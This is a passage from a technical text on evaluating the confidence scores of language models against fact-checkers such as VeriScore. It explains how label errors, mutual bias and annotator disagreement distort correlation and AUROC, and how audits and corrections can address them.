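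BAFE accepts a claim if either Wikipedia or the web search supports it. This should reduce false rejections, but it also gives a false claim two chances to be accepted. The overall agreement rate doesn't show which effect is larger. In the rest of the study, over 90% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies were supported. A checker that accepted every claim in a set like that would agree with people more than 90% of the time.

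Cohen's kappa is meant to correct for such agreement by chance. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two sides assigned their labels independently, each keeping its own share of "supported" labels. In the 50-claim example, both the people and the checker label 70% of claims as true, so pₑ is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. The observed agreement is 0.68, and kappa is 0.10/0.42, or 0.24. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A checker that accepts everything has a kappa of 0, however many of the claims are true.

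Kappa also falls when one label becomes more common, even if the observed agreement stays the same. Suppose that people and a checker agree on 84% of claims and use "supported" equally often:

| Share labelled "supported" | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.11 |

Agreement in the last row is barely above chance, although the checker mislabels the same number of claims as in the first row. A kappa value is therefore hard to interpret without the share of claims that each side labels as supported. Kappa also treats false acceptances and false rejections alike, so it can't show whether a checker is too strict or too lenient.

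### VeriScore rejects too much

Amatya and colleagues' audit does show the direction of the errors. They drew 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, with at most one from any response. Within each model, they sampled evenly across the combinations of VeriScore's verdict and the relevance label. Two of the authors labelled the claims independently, without seeing the automatic labels. They saw the prompt, the claim, the sentence it came from and the neighbouring sentences, up to ten web search results and, for biographies, up to ten Wikipedia passages. They had to judge from this evidence alone and could answer "cannot tell", which counted as unsupported.

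The two annotators judged 24 of the 300 items not to be claims at all. On web evidence, they agreed with each other on 78% of the 261 claims that both labelled (kappa 0.50). VeriScore agreed with 84% of the 203 labels they shared (kappa 0.65). From the published rates, the counts must have been roughly as follows:

| | Annotators: supported | Annotators: unsupported | VeriScore correct |
|---|---|---|---|
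| VeriScore accepts | 118 | 4 | 97% |
| VeriScore rejects | 28 | 53 | 65% |

The evidence supports almost every claim that VeriScore accepts, but also more than a third of the claims it rejects. Amatya and colleagues conclude that VeriScore's factuality scores are, if anything, too low.

The audit probably overstates VeriScore's accuracy, because the 84% excludes the 58 claims on which the annotators disagreed, and those are likely to be the hardest. It also misses retrieval failures. If the search finds nothing on a true claim, the annotators answer "cannot tell" and VeriScore's rejection counts as correct. More than 35% of the rejected claims could therefore be true.

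The error rates also depend on the source of the evidence. When Amatya and colleagues used the same verdict model with Wikipedia passages, the annotators confirmed 76% of its acceptances and 78% of its rejections. A study that changes the search engine or document collection needs a new audit, even if the rest of the checker stays the same.

### When annotators disagree

Agreement was much lower in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026), which collected 958 claims that GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar had made about 50 scientific concepts, ten from each of five fields. Two annotators per field, each with at least a bachelor's degree in it, judged whether each claim was worth checking and, if so, whether a survey paper and web snippets supported it.

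| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Between annotators: is the claim worth checking? | 77% | 0.29 |
| Between annotators: is it factual? | 72% | 0.30 |
| VeriScore and annotators: is it factual? | 69% | 0.27 |
| OpenFActScore and annotators: is it factual? | 61% | 0.05 |

VeriScore agreed with the human annotators almost as often as they agreed with each other, so its low kappa is weak evidence that the checker is poor. The comparison with OpenFActScore is biased towards VeriScore, because the annotators relied mainly on the web snippets that VeriScore had retrieved, while OpenFActScore used the survey paper on each topic. Across 15,000 responses from six models, the two checkers' scores had a correlation of only 0.22, so a confidence score could correlate well with one and hardly at all with the other.

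Agreement on factuality was highest in the life sciences, with a kappa of 0.57. In the arts and humanities, kappa was only 0.06, which Abu Ahmad and colleagues attribute to subjectivity. But raw agreement there was 73%, slightly above the overall rate, so the low kappa may come largely from imbalanced labels. If both annotators had called about 83% of claims supported, they would have agreed on 71% by chance. The counts for each pair of labels would be more useful than kappa alone for judging whether one field is more subjective than another.

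An earlier, smaller check found much better agreement. In *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) had six people label sentences from two systems as factual or not, and found kappas of 0.61 and 0.65 between people and VeriScore. They sampled sentences evenly by the number of errors VeriScore found, which stops one label from dominating. They also left out 25 of the 120 annotations because the annotator could not decide. That left 95 across both systems, so each kappa could easily be off by 0.2. Even so, the contrast suggests that agreement on general topics is a poor guide to agreement on scientific ones.

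Low agreement between people also limits what an audit can show. Suppose every claim has a correct label and two annotators make independent errors at the same rate. If they agree 72% of the time, each is right about 83% of the time, because 0.83² + 0.17² is about 0.72. A perfect checker would then appear to be wrong on about 17% of claims when compared with a single annotator.

Adding annotators helps correct careless mistakes, because independent errors tend to cancel in a majority vote. But some claims have no clear answer. One source may support a claim while another contradicts it, or the evidence may cover the event but not the date. People can also disagree about whether "a hallmark of animation" is a fact. A majority vote still gives these claims a label, but the label mostly reflects which reading more annotators chose.

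FActScore assumes that whether a claim is supported is beyond reasonable dispute. When that assumption fails for some claims, it makes more sense to count them separately than to label them "supported" or "unsupported". A study can then compute its correlation with the disputed claims left out, with all of them counted as supported, and with all of them counted as unsupported. If the results are similar, the disputed claims don't affect the correlation much.

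### Some models get harsher verdicts than others

Godbole and Jia found that a checker's error rate varies with the text and with the model that wrote it, which makes the checker less useful for comparing models than one with a constant error rate. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three smaller open models as checkers on 11 datasets with human labels. Each claim came with the document to judge it against, so none of the errors come from web search. These checkers are now old, but the variation is a good reason to test a newer one too.

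Researchers often rank fact-checking models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. Two checkers can have the same balanced accuracy but make opposite mistakes. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, an open model, had nearly the reverse rates. On five of 14 subsets of the data, the two checkers agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected.

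Differences between checkers affect estimates of how often a model makes errors. On one set of summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 12.3 percentage points, while another checker with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11.2. A checker's bias can also vary with the model being checked. On news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the error rate of small models by 7.3 points and that of larger models by 0.8. If a small and a large model both had a true error rate of 10%, their estimated rates would be about 17% and 11%.

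Godbole and Jia also tested whether the fact-checkers found the same significant differences between pairs of models as the human labels did. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong on 26% of pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on 20%, either reporting a difference that the human labels didn't show or missing one that they did. Neither checker reversed a significant difference. A large gap between two models is therefore more trustworthy than a small one, and a study that pools several models should check that the labels are equally accurate for each model.

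If the checker outputs a number, researchers can adjust the cutoff for accepting a claim. Godbole and Jia chose the cutoff that made the estimated error rate correct on one model's responses, then applied it to five other models' responses. The average absolute error in the estimates fell from 14.4 to 3.4 points on a question-answering set and from 15.4 to 6.0 points on texts written from business data. Choosing the cutoff with the best balanced accuracy instead raised the error to 20.2 and 19.3 points. Even when the estimated error rate is correct, wrong labels may again be cancelling out, so a study that uses claim-level labels still has to audit them.

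### Auditing a fact-checker on your own data

Amatya and colleagues' design is a good model for an audit, with a few additions:

1. Run the checker on the responses in the study, and save each claim with its verdict, its evidence and the model that wrote the response.
2. Draw equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims at random, covering every model and taking at most one claim from each response. If the checker accepts 90% of claims, a simple random sample of 300 would contain only about 30 rejections. With 150 of each, the 95% interval for each rate extends at most 8 points either way.
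3. Write the labelling rules before anyone starts. They should include a "cannot tell" option and explain how to label a claim when the evidence covers only part of it.
4. Have two people label every claim independently, without seeing the verdict, the confidence score or each other's labels. They should see the prompt and the surrounding text.
5. Ask for two judgements: whether the checker's evidence supports the claim, and whether the claim is true after a free search. If the evidence is silent but the claim turns out to be true, the fault is in retrieval. If the evidence supports the claim and the checker rejected it, the fault is in the verdict.
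6. Record how often the annotators agree before they discuss anything. Then have a third person settle the disagreements, and report how many claims remain disputed.
7. Report the share of accepted claims that people confirm and the share of rejected claims that they confirm, with the counts, for all models together and for each one.

Responses from the most accurate model alone are a poor basis for an audit because they contain few unsupported claims. Godbole and Jia found that corrections based on such responses could make estimates for other models much worse.

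Annotators can't find the claims that a checker missed by looking only at a sample of the claims it extracted. They also need to read some whole responses and compare them with the lists of extracted claims. When Rajendhran and colleagues did this for 21 VeriFastScore outputs with 401 claims, they found that 29% of the outputs had missing claims.

Because the audit deliberately includes extra claims from one of the two groups, its overall agreement rate doesn't apply to the full data. The rates from step 7 have to be weighted by how often the checker accepts and rejects claims in the study. In Amatya and colleagues' data, VeriScore accepted about 43% of the claims in the original Llama model's biographies. If the audit's rates of 97% and 65% hold there, 1,000 claims would divide as follows:

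| | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore accepts | 417 | 13 | 430 |
| VeriScore rejects | 200 | 370 | 570 |
| Total | 617 | 383 | 1,000 |

VeriScore would label 43% of claims as supported, when about 62% are. Its labels would agree with people's on 79% of claims, compared with 84% in the audit sample. The table also gives the two error rates needed to calculate how labeling errors change a correlation. VeriScore rejects 32% of supported claims and accepts 3% of unsupported ones. The rate of rejecting supported claims would have been 19% if taken directly from the audit sample, because the sample contains a larger share of accepted claims than the full set does.

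These figures are only illustrative because the audit's rates combine six models and two kinds of prompt. The rate for rejected claims is also uncertain because it comes from about 81 claims. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 75%, so the true share of supported claims could be anywhere from 56% to 67%.

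## What errors in the labels and scores do to the correlation

A fact-checker's mistakes can make a confidence score look better or worse than it is. Mistakes unrelated to confidence pull the correlation towards 0 and AUROC towards 0.5. If the checker tends to reject true claims that have low confidence, the same number of mistakes can make a poor score look good.

### Errors unrelated to confidence

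Charles Spearman, after whom the rank coefficient is named, published the standard formula for this weakening, called attenuation, in 1904:

observed r = true r · √(Rₓ · R_y)

Rₓ and R_y are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning the share of each measurement's variance that comes from real differences rather than random error. The square root of a measurement's reliability is the correlation between its measured and true values. If confidence and factuality have a true correlation of 0.80, and a checker's scores correlate at 0.88 with true factuality, the observed correlation is 0.80 × 0.88, or 0.70. An equally noisy confidence score would lower it further, to 0.62.

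A checker that often mislabels individual claims can still score whole responses fairly reliably, because random errors partly cancel. Suppose biographies have 25 claims each, and the share of true claims, F, has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Suppose also that the checker rejects 32% of true claims and accepts 3% of false ones, the rates estimated for VeriScore in the previous section. A biography's expected score is then 0.03 + 0.65F. This linear distortion doesn't change Pearson's coefficient, but the random errors around the line reduce a true correlation of 0.80 to 0.62, or to 0.69 if each biography has 50 claims.

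Label errors weaken the observed correlation more when responses are similar in quality. If the standard deviation of factuality were 0.075 instead of 0.15, the observed correlation would be only 0.42, with the true correlation still at 0.80. Label errors are therefore a third possible reason for GPT-4's weak result in the LUQ study, besides its narrow range of scores and the chance that LUQ works less well on better models.

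For single claims, the effect of label errors on AUROC depends on what share of each kind of label is right. Let a be the share of "supported" labels that are right, b the share of "unsupported" labels that are right, and A the true AUROC. A pair of claims, one with each label, falls into one of four groups, depending on which of its labels are right. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four groups in its derivation.

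| Labels in the pair | Share of pairs | Chance that the claim labelled "supported" has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | ab | A |
| Only "supported" is right, so both claims are true | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| Only "unsupported" is right, so both claims are false | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| Both wrong | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 − A |

Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives

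observed AUROC = A(a + b − 1) + 1 − (a + b)/2

This equals 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1), so the errors multiply A's distance from 0.5 by a + b − 1. If half the claims are true and the checker flips each label with probability p, then a and b are both 1 − p and the formula becomes A(1 − 2p) + p. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive this form.

Their version works only when the classes are balanced, and most factuality data is unbalanced. If a score has a true AUROC of 0.80, flipping 10% of the labels lowers it to 0.74 when half the claims are true, but to about 0.65 when 90% are. In the second case, out of 1,000 claims, the checker labels 90 false claims and 90 true ones "unsupported", so half of those labels are wrong. With VeriScore's audited figures of 97% for a and 65% for b, the same score would have an observed AUROC of about 0.69.

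Those audited figures would also change with the base rate, which is the share of claims that are true. In the next table, the base rate varies while the checker's error rates and the true AUROC of 0.80 stay fixed.

| Share of claims that are true | Checker flips 10% of labels | Checker rejects 32% of true claims and accepts 3% of false ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
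| 80% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 95% | 0.59 | 0.54 |

A confidence score can look almost useless on a very accurate model because most of the "errors" it misses are true claims that the checker mislabeled. A checker that was good enough for models with 60% factuality may be too noisy for models with 95%.

Readers can easily put the wrong quantities into the formula, because Santilli and colleagues call a the "true positive rate", which usually means the share of true claims that a checker accepts. With 90% of claims true and 10% of labels flipped, that share is 0.90, while a is 0.99 and b is 0.50. Using 0.90 for both a and b would give 0.74 instead of 0.65.

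Errors of this kind don't change how confidence methods rank in large samples, as long as a + b is above 1, because they multiply every method's distance from 0.5 by the same factor. Santilli and colleagues call the estimate "noisy but *unbiased*" in their main text, although their appendix shows that the errors pull it towards 0.5. They are right about the ranking, which is what they mean to defend.

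Smaller gaps are harder to detect, though. Two methods with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.77 would appear only 0.019 apart under VeriScore's audited figures. To separate them with the same certainty, a study would need about 2.6 times as many claims as it would with error-free labels.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *MCQA-Eval* that the ranking of six confidence methods changed when they added random noise to the measure of correctness. This does not contradict the formula. They added the noise to a graded score, which changes the labels of borderline answers more often than those of clear ones. If borderline answers also tend to have moderate confidence, the errors are not independent of confidence. Methods that perform similarly can also swap places by chance in a finite test set.

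### Errors related to confidence

The eight claims about Chadwick Boseman show how label errors can make a score look better than it is. Agreement with the other two samples had an AUROC of 0.75 against the hand labels. Both true claims about his degree had an agreement of zero because the other samples left them out. Suppose that the checker's source also leaves out the subject and year of the degree, so the checker wrongly rejects both claims. All four claims still labelled "supported" now have full agreement and no claim labelled "unsupported" does, so the two label errors raise AUROC to 1.00.

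Obscure details are less likely to appear in other samples, and also less likely to appear in the checker's source. Santilli and colleagues call such a shared influence a mutual bias, and prove its effect with the same four groups of pairs. If the checker is more likely to wrongly accept a claim when confidence is high, and to wrongly reject one when confidence is low, the claim labelled "supported" has higher confidence more often in every group. If the errors follow the opposite pattern, that claim has higher confidence less often.

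They conclude that AUROC is too high in the first case and too low in the second. But the proof compares the observed AUROC with the AUROC that unrelated errors would give, which is already below the true value. A mild mutual bias in a score's favour can therefore still leave its AUROC too low, though less so than for other methods, while a strong bias pushes it above the true value.

Mutual bias can also change the ranking of the methods, because the size of the shift differs between them. Suppose a checker judges 200 short answers and 200 long ones, where half of each group is true, and is more lenient with the short ones.

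| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| False answers accepted | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

A confidence score that is higher only because an answer is short has a true AUROC of 0.50, but its observed AUROC with this checker's labels is 0.60. Another score has a true AUROC of 0.65 and is unrelated to length. Both a and b are 0.80, so its observed AUROC is 0.59. The useless score therefore ranks above the better one, and a larger sample would not correct the order.

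Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect in short question answering, where models answered in one brief sentence. They combined four datasets, four models of about seven billion parameters, eight confidence methods and seven ways of judging correctness. Some judging methods counted the words that the model's answer shared with a reference answer, some compared numerical representations of the two texts, and some used a language model.

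Answer length can affect both the confidence and the factuality score. The probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities, each below 1, so longer answers tend to get lower confidence. ROUGE-L F1, a common measure of word overlap, penalises words that are not in the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29, below the usual cutoff of 0.5.

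The ranking of the confidence methods depended on how correctness was judged. Answer length, used as a baseline, was competitive with real confidence methods under word overlap and text similarity, but came last under the language model judges. To find out which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people judge each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The language model judges agreed most with these human judgments. Some of the other measures showed no agreement with them because a badly chosen cutoff gave nearly every answer the same label.

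This is good evidence that length distorted earlier comparisons that used word overlap, but length may still carry information. Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged over several language model judges and still found answer length among the top three methods in 31% of cases, compared with 12.5% for perplexity. They used different models and did not restrict answers to one sentence in the same way. Long answers can also be genuinely less accurate, as the section on question mix explained, and a length-based score deserves credit for the part of its performance that comes from this.

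Claim-by-claim fact-checkers don't count shared words, so ROUGE-L's specific fault matters little for biographies. The subject's obscurity and the wording of the text are more likely to distort the correlation. Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual words may both lower a model's confidence and cause the correctness measure to mark a right answer wrong. They also warn that writing style could affect both stated confidence and a language model's verdict on the answer, which would be harder to notice than an effect of length.

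### When one model supplies both the confidence and the verdict

A model that has learned a falsehood may state it with high confidence and then mark it as true when used as the fact-checker. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model for both roles could inflate a method's measured performance. They add that the fact-checker's low error rate limits this effect, but even a few errors can inflate the result if they fall on false claims that the model stated confidently.

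Suppose a model makes 800 true claims and 200 false ones, and its confidence in each is either high or low. It has high confidence in 640 of the true claims and 60 of the false ones, which gives a true AUROC of 0.75. The same model then checks the claims, and its only mistakes are to accept the 60 false claims in which it has high confidence. Every claim labelled "unsupported" now has low confidence, and AUROC rises to 0.91, although 94% of the labels are right. If the checker had accepted 60 false claims at random, AUROC would have been 0.73.

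Choosing another model from the same family may not help much, since models trained on similar data can share misconceptions. Liu and colleagues also note that language model judges may favour answers written by themselves or by similar models. A verdict model from a different developer, given retrieved evidence, is less likely to repeat the first model's mistakes. Other shared components are also worth checking, such as a model that splits the text into claims for both the confidence score and the fact-check.

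Researchers can test for mutual bias directly with a human audit. They take the claims that people judged true and compare the mean confidence of those the checker accepted with the mean confidence of those it rejected, then do the same for the claims that people judged false. If the checker's errors are unrelated to confidence, the two means should be about equal within each group. A clear gap in either group shows that the simple formulas for attenuation don't apply.

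Such a test needs many checker mistakes. In the audit of VeriScore by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore accepted about 118 true claims and rejected 28. With these counts, the standard error of the difference in mean confidence is about a fifth of the standard deviation of confidence, so the test would often miss a moderate gap. The test would be useless for false claims, because VeriScore wrongly accepted only about four.

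### What a validated checker guarantees

Studies often defend their labels by citing the checker's correlation with human scores. In the LUQ study, confidence correlated at 0.85 with FActScore for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and FActScore correlated at 0.88 with human scores. These two correlations do not imply that confidence correlates strongly with human judgement.

Three Pearson correlations measured on the same responses do constrain each other. If confidence correlates at r₁ with the checker and the checker at r₂ with people, the correlation between confidence and people must lie in the range

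r₁r₂ ± √( (1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²) )

With 0.85 and 0.88, the product is 0.75 and the term after the ± sign is 0.25, so the correlation between confidence and the truth can be anywhere from about 0.50 to 1.00. At the upper end, confidence tracks the truth almost perfectly, and the checker's errors lower the measured correlation. At the lower end, confidence tracks both the truth and the checker's errors. If the errors are random and unrelated to confidence, Spearman's formula gives 0.85 / 0.88, or 0.97, which is close to the top of the range.

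| Confidence and checker | Checker and people | Lowest possible correlation of confidence with people | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.91 |

Correlations of about 0.60 are common for newer models. Even if the checker's scores correlate at 0.88 with people's, a correlation of 0.60 with the checker guarantees almost nothing about the correlation with human judgement. If the observed correlation were 0.85, the checker would need to correlate at 0.97 with people to guarantee a correlation of at least 0.70 with human judgement.

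The lower bound of 0.50 is not guaranteed for the LUQ study. The correlation of 0.88 comes from 50 passages, and its 95% interval extends down to 0.80, which would lower the bound to 0.36. The correlation of 0.85 comes from a different, larger set of biographies, and the formula holds only if both correlations describe the same population.

Correlating the confidence score directly with the human scores on the same 50 passages would be simpler and more informative. If the result were 0.85, its 95% interval would run from 0.75 to 0.91, which is much narrower than the range from 0.50 to 1.00 and requires no assumption about the checker.

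### Errors in the confidence score

Confidence scores contain random error too. Agreement between samples is only a rough estimate when there are few samples. Suppose the probability that another sample repeats a claim has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 across claims. The share of samples that repeat the claim then has a reliability of 0.74 with five samples and 0.92 with 20. A correlation of 0.70 with unlimited samples would fall to 0.60 with five and 0.67 with 20.

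Wrong factuality labels affect only the test, so correcting for them gives a better estimate of how the confidence score performs. Noise in the confidence score also attenuates the correlation, but it remains when someone uses the score. A developer who plans to draw five samples per question should therefore report the result for five samples, without correcting for their noise.

Stated confidence can change far more with the wording of the request. Ghosh and colleagues asked their five Qwen2.5 models for confidence in three ways:

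- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 2 and a pass scored 0

The threshold set in advance for evidence of a stable underlying confidence was Spearman correlations of at least 0.60. The observed correlations were all lower: 0.13 between the number and the label, −0.07 between the number and the choice, and 0.25 between the label and the choice.

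The numerical answers correlate weakly with the other formats partly because they vary so little. Of 15,000 numerical answers, 13,121 were 90 or higher. But the models' answers also conflict with each other. Under the scoring rule, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, if it answers, which is positive whenever p is above two thirds. A model that is really 90% sure should therefore always answer, yet the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they stated a confidence of at least 90.

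These models have at most seven billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. The result is still a strong reason to test stated confidence with several wordings. If one wording gives a correlation of 0.50 with factuality and another gives 0.10, reporting only the 0.50 tells readers more about the prompt than about the model. Researchers also have to choose the wording using data outside the test set, because otherwise they are just selecting the highest correlation.

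### Reducing or correcting label errors

Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with bad labels. These methods differ mainly in whether they can handle mutual bias and whether they still test the text that a model would write.

| Method | Random label errors | Mutual bias | Tests the model's own factual writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One validated language model judge | Fewer, if the judge is accurate | Remains if the judge shares it | Yes |
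| Average of results from several judges | Same pull towards 0.5, less variation | Partly cancels if the judges' biases differ | Yes |
| Multiple-choice options | Largely avoided | Largely avoided | No |
| Tasks with exact answers | Avoided if the matching is right | Avoided if the matching is right | No |
| Correction from human labels | Corrected | Corrected, with a wider interval | Yes |

Santilli and colleagues recommend a language model judge, validated against human judgments on the task in question. Their 450 human-labelled answers support this as a clear improvement over word overlap. It helps less with long-form factuality, where most studies already use a language model to give the verdicts. Their judge also had an easier task, since it only had to decide whether a short answer matched a reference, while a judge checking biographies has to find and interpret evidence.

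#### Several judges

Even with a good judge, researchers can still choose among labelling rules. When Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favourable rule for each confidence method, other methods gained as well as the least-likely-token score mentioned earlier. The table shows how often four others of the 14 methods reached the top three.

| Confidence method | Average of language model judges | Most favourable choice |
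|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the most likely answer | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44% |
| TokenSAR, which gives important words more weight | 6% | 6% |

TokenSAR was the only one of the 14 that gained nothing. The choices included word-overlap measures, so a researcher choosing only among language model judges would probably gain less.

One paper's remedy is to compute AUROC separately with labels from judges that differ in model, prompt and random sampling, then average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04, so two researchers using different judges could easily get results that differ by more than the gap between competing methods. Averaging over four judges halved the standard deviation, and adding judges beyond about ten brought little further benefit. The judging cost about $40 for the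 whole set of experiments.

The sampling method guarantees this halving. Ielanskyi and colleagues drew judges at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool of up to 14 and measured how much the average varied. The standard deviation of an average of four independent draws is always half that of a single draw. The experiment shows how much the choice of judge matters, but it can't show whether the average is close to the true AUROC.

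Averaging results across judges also does not remove attenuation. If each of three judges independently flips 10% of balanced labels, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 with each judge, so the average is also 0.74. Taking a majority vote on each label before computing AUROC would reduce the error rate to 2.8% and give an AUROC of 0.78. The vote helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Judges that all rely on the same incomplete Wikipedia page, for example, may all reject the same true claim.

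Disagreement between judges can help researchers find faulty questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 questions in TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, on which the judges disagreed most. Most had obvious faults. One asked who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year", without giving the year. Another had the reference answer "(Wild) at", probably a garbled "wild cat". No judge can reliably label answers to such questions, so a researcher can remove them before comparing confidence methods. Removing every disputed item automatically is riskier. Liu and colleagues warn that it can bias the selection, since the remaining items may be the easy ones.

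#### Multiple-choice options as answers

MCQA-Eval avoids the judge by using answers already known to be right or wrong. Liu and colleagues turn a multiple-choice question into an open one, insert each option as though the model had written it, and compute the confidence score for that text. For a question about how people generally describe climate, the options include "sand" and "local weather conditions", and a good confidence score should be higher for the second. For methods based on agreement, the model first writes its own answers to the open question, and the score measures how well each option agrees with them.

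MCQA-Eval tested 12 confidence methods on four models and five datasets. On a set of 926 science questions, it compared its ranking of the methods with the ranking from the usual approach, in which GPT-4o-mini judged the models' own answers. The ranking from the usual approach changed with the cutoff for calling an answer correct. At a cutoff of 0.9, it matched the MCQA-Eval ranking exactly for the six methods based on the model's internals, and differed only in the order of third and fourth place for the six based on agreement. At 0.5 and 0.7, the match was worse.

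Liu and colleagues admit that nobody knows which cutoff is right, so the match at 0.9 is weak evidence that MCQA-Eval gives the correct ranking. The larger problem is the choice of false answers. A model's own errors had a high enough probability to be generated, while a test-setter's wrong options may include something as implausible as "sand". A confidence measure can easily give low scores to such options and still fail to detect the model's real mistakes. The test may also underrate classifiers trained on a model's internal states, because they were trained on text that the model wrote itself and may do worse on inserted text. Liu and colleagues recommend the method as an addition to tests on generated answers, which seems right.

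#### Tasks with exact answers

Unlike MCQA-Eval, SALT's exact-answer tasks test text that the model wrote. Amit and colleagues argue that splitting free text into claims and checking them adds enough noise to severely skew measures of uncertainty. The formula for AUROC supports their concern, especially for accurate models. SALT has no noise from evidence or verdicts, so fact-checking errors can't explain a low within-response AUROC there.

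Even when a question has an exact answer, an automatic grader can fail to recognize it. When Ghosh and colleagues audited 200 automatically graded answers, people agreed with 195 of the grades. The other five were correct mathematical answers that a program had rejected because of their formatting. That program had graded about 50 answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues graded computer code with tests instead of matching its text, and these tests accept different solutions as long as they work.

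The drawback of SALT is that its tasks are less like ordinary factual writing. To write a biography, a model has to recall facts, choose which to include and put them into words, and several versions can be equally correct. In SALT, it computes or copies an answer in a fixed order. Low confidence in a matrix entry may reflect a hard calculation, while low confidence in a birth date may reflect a fact that was rare in the training data, so a method that detects one kind of error may not detect the other.

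Amit and colleagues found that the ranking of confidence methods on SALT agreed much better with their ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, than with their ranking on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Ielanskyi and colleagues also found that the best confidence method differed between question answering, code and writing under constraints. An exact-answer task is therefore a good way to find faults in a confidence method or in the test itself, but a poor way to choose the best method for biographies.

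#### Correction from a human-labelled sample

With human labels for some of the claims, a researcher can reverse the AUROC formula:

true AUROC = 0.5 + (observed AUROC − 0.5) / (a + b − 1)

Correcting an observed AUROC of 0.686 using VeriScore's 97% and 65% recovers 0.80. Uncertainty in those percentages makes the corrected value uncertain too. If b could be anywhere from 55% to 75%, the corrected AUROC could range from 0.76 to 0.86, before counting sampling error in the observed value.

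Mutual bias makes this correction increase the error instead of reducing it. In the example where one model supplied both the confidence and the verdict, the true AUROC was 0.75 and the observed AUROC was 0.91. About 93% of the "supported" labels and all of the "unsupported" ones were correct, so the formula would raise the observed AUROC to 0.94. Dividing a Pearson coefficient by the square root of a reliability has the same problem.

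A better correction uses the human-labelled claims to measure the checker's effect on the result itself:

corrected AUROC = checker's AUROC on all claims + (human AUROC − checker's AUROC) on the labelled sample

Suppose AUROC is 0.69 on all claims with the checker's labels. On a random sample that people have also labelled, it is 0.78 with the human labels and 0.70 with the checker's. Adding the difference of 0.08 to 0.69 gives a corrected value of 0.77. This correction works even when the checker's errors are related to confidence, because the sample contains the same relationship. It also works for Pearson's coefficient when people score whole responses in the sample.

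The sample has to represent the full set, so an audit with equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims needs weights, as in the previous section. The interval should come from a bootstrap that resamples people or questions and repeats the whole calculation on each draw.

The correction is most precise when the checker's labels agree closely with the human labels. If they agree poorly, it may be no more precise than using the human labels alone. With 150 true and 150 false claims, treated as independent, an AUROC of 0.80 estimated from human labels alone has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.05. That is too wide for a study whose conclusion depends on a few hundredths of AUROC, but 300 human labels are enough to tell whether a confidence score can distinguish false claims from true ones at all. A study that plans to audit its fact-checker will have collected these labels anyway.

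## Why a strong correlation does not establish calibration

A researcher could measure a correlation with perfect labels, on a large and varied set of questions, and still not know whether 90% of the claims given a confidence of 0.9 are true. Correlation coefficients, AUROC and PRR depend on how the confidence scores compare with one another, not on whether the scores are too high or too low.

### The same correlation at a different level

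Take the six responses used earlier to compare the coefficients, and replace every confidence score c with 0.8 + 0.2c.

| Response | Factuality | Original confidence | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| F | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The new scores are in the same order as the old ones, and all the gaps between them have shrunk by the same factor. Pearson's coefficient is still 0.93, Spearman's 0.89 and Kendall's 0.73, and AUROC and PRR are also unchanged. But mean confidence has risen from 0.63 to 0.93, while mean factuality is still 0.65. Response A, which has a factuality score of 0.40, now has a confidence of 0.89. Other numbers in place of 0.8 and 0.2 could put mean confidence almost anywhere between 0 and 1 without changing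 the coefficients.

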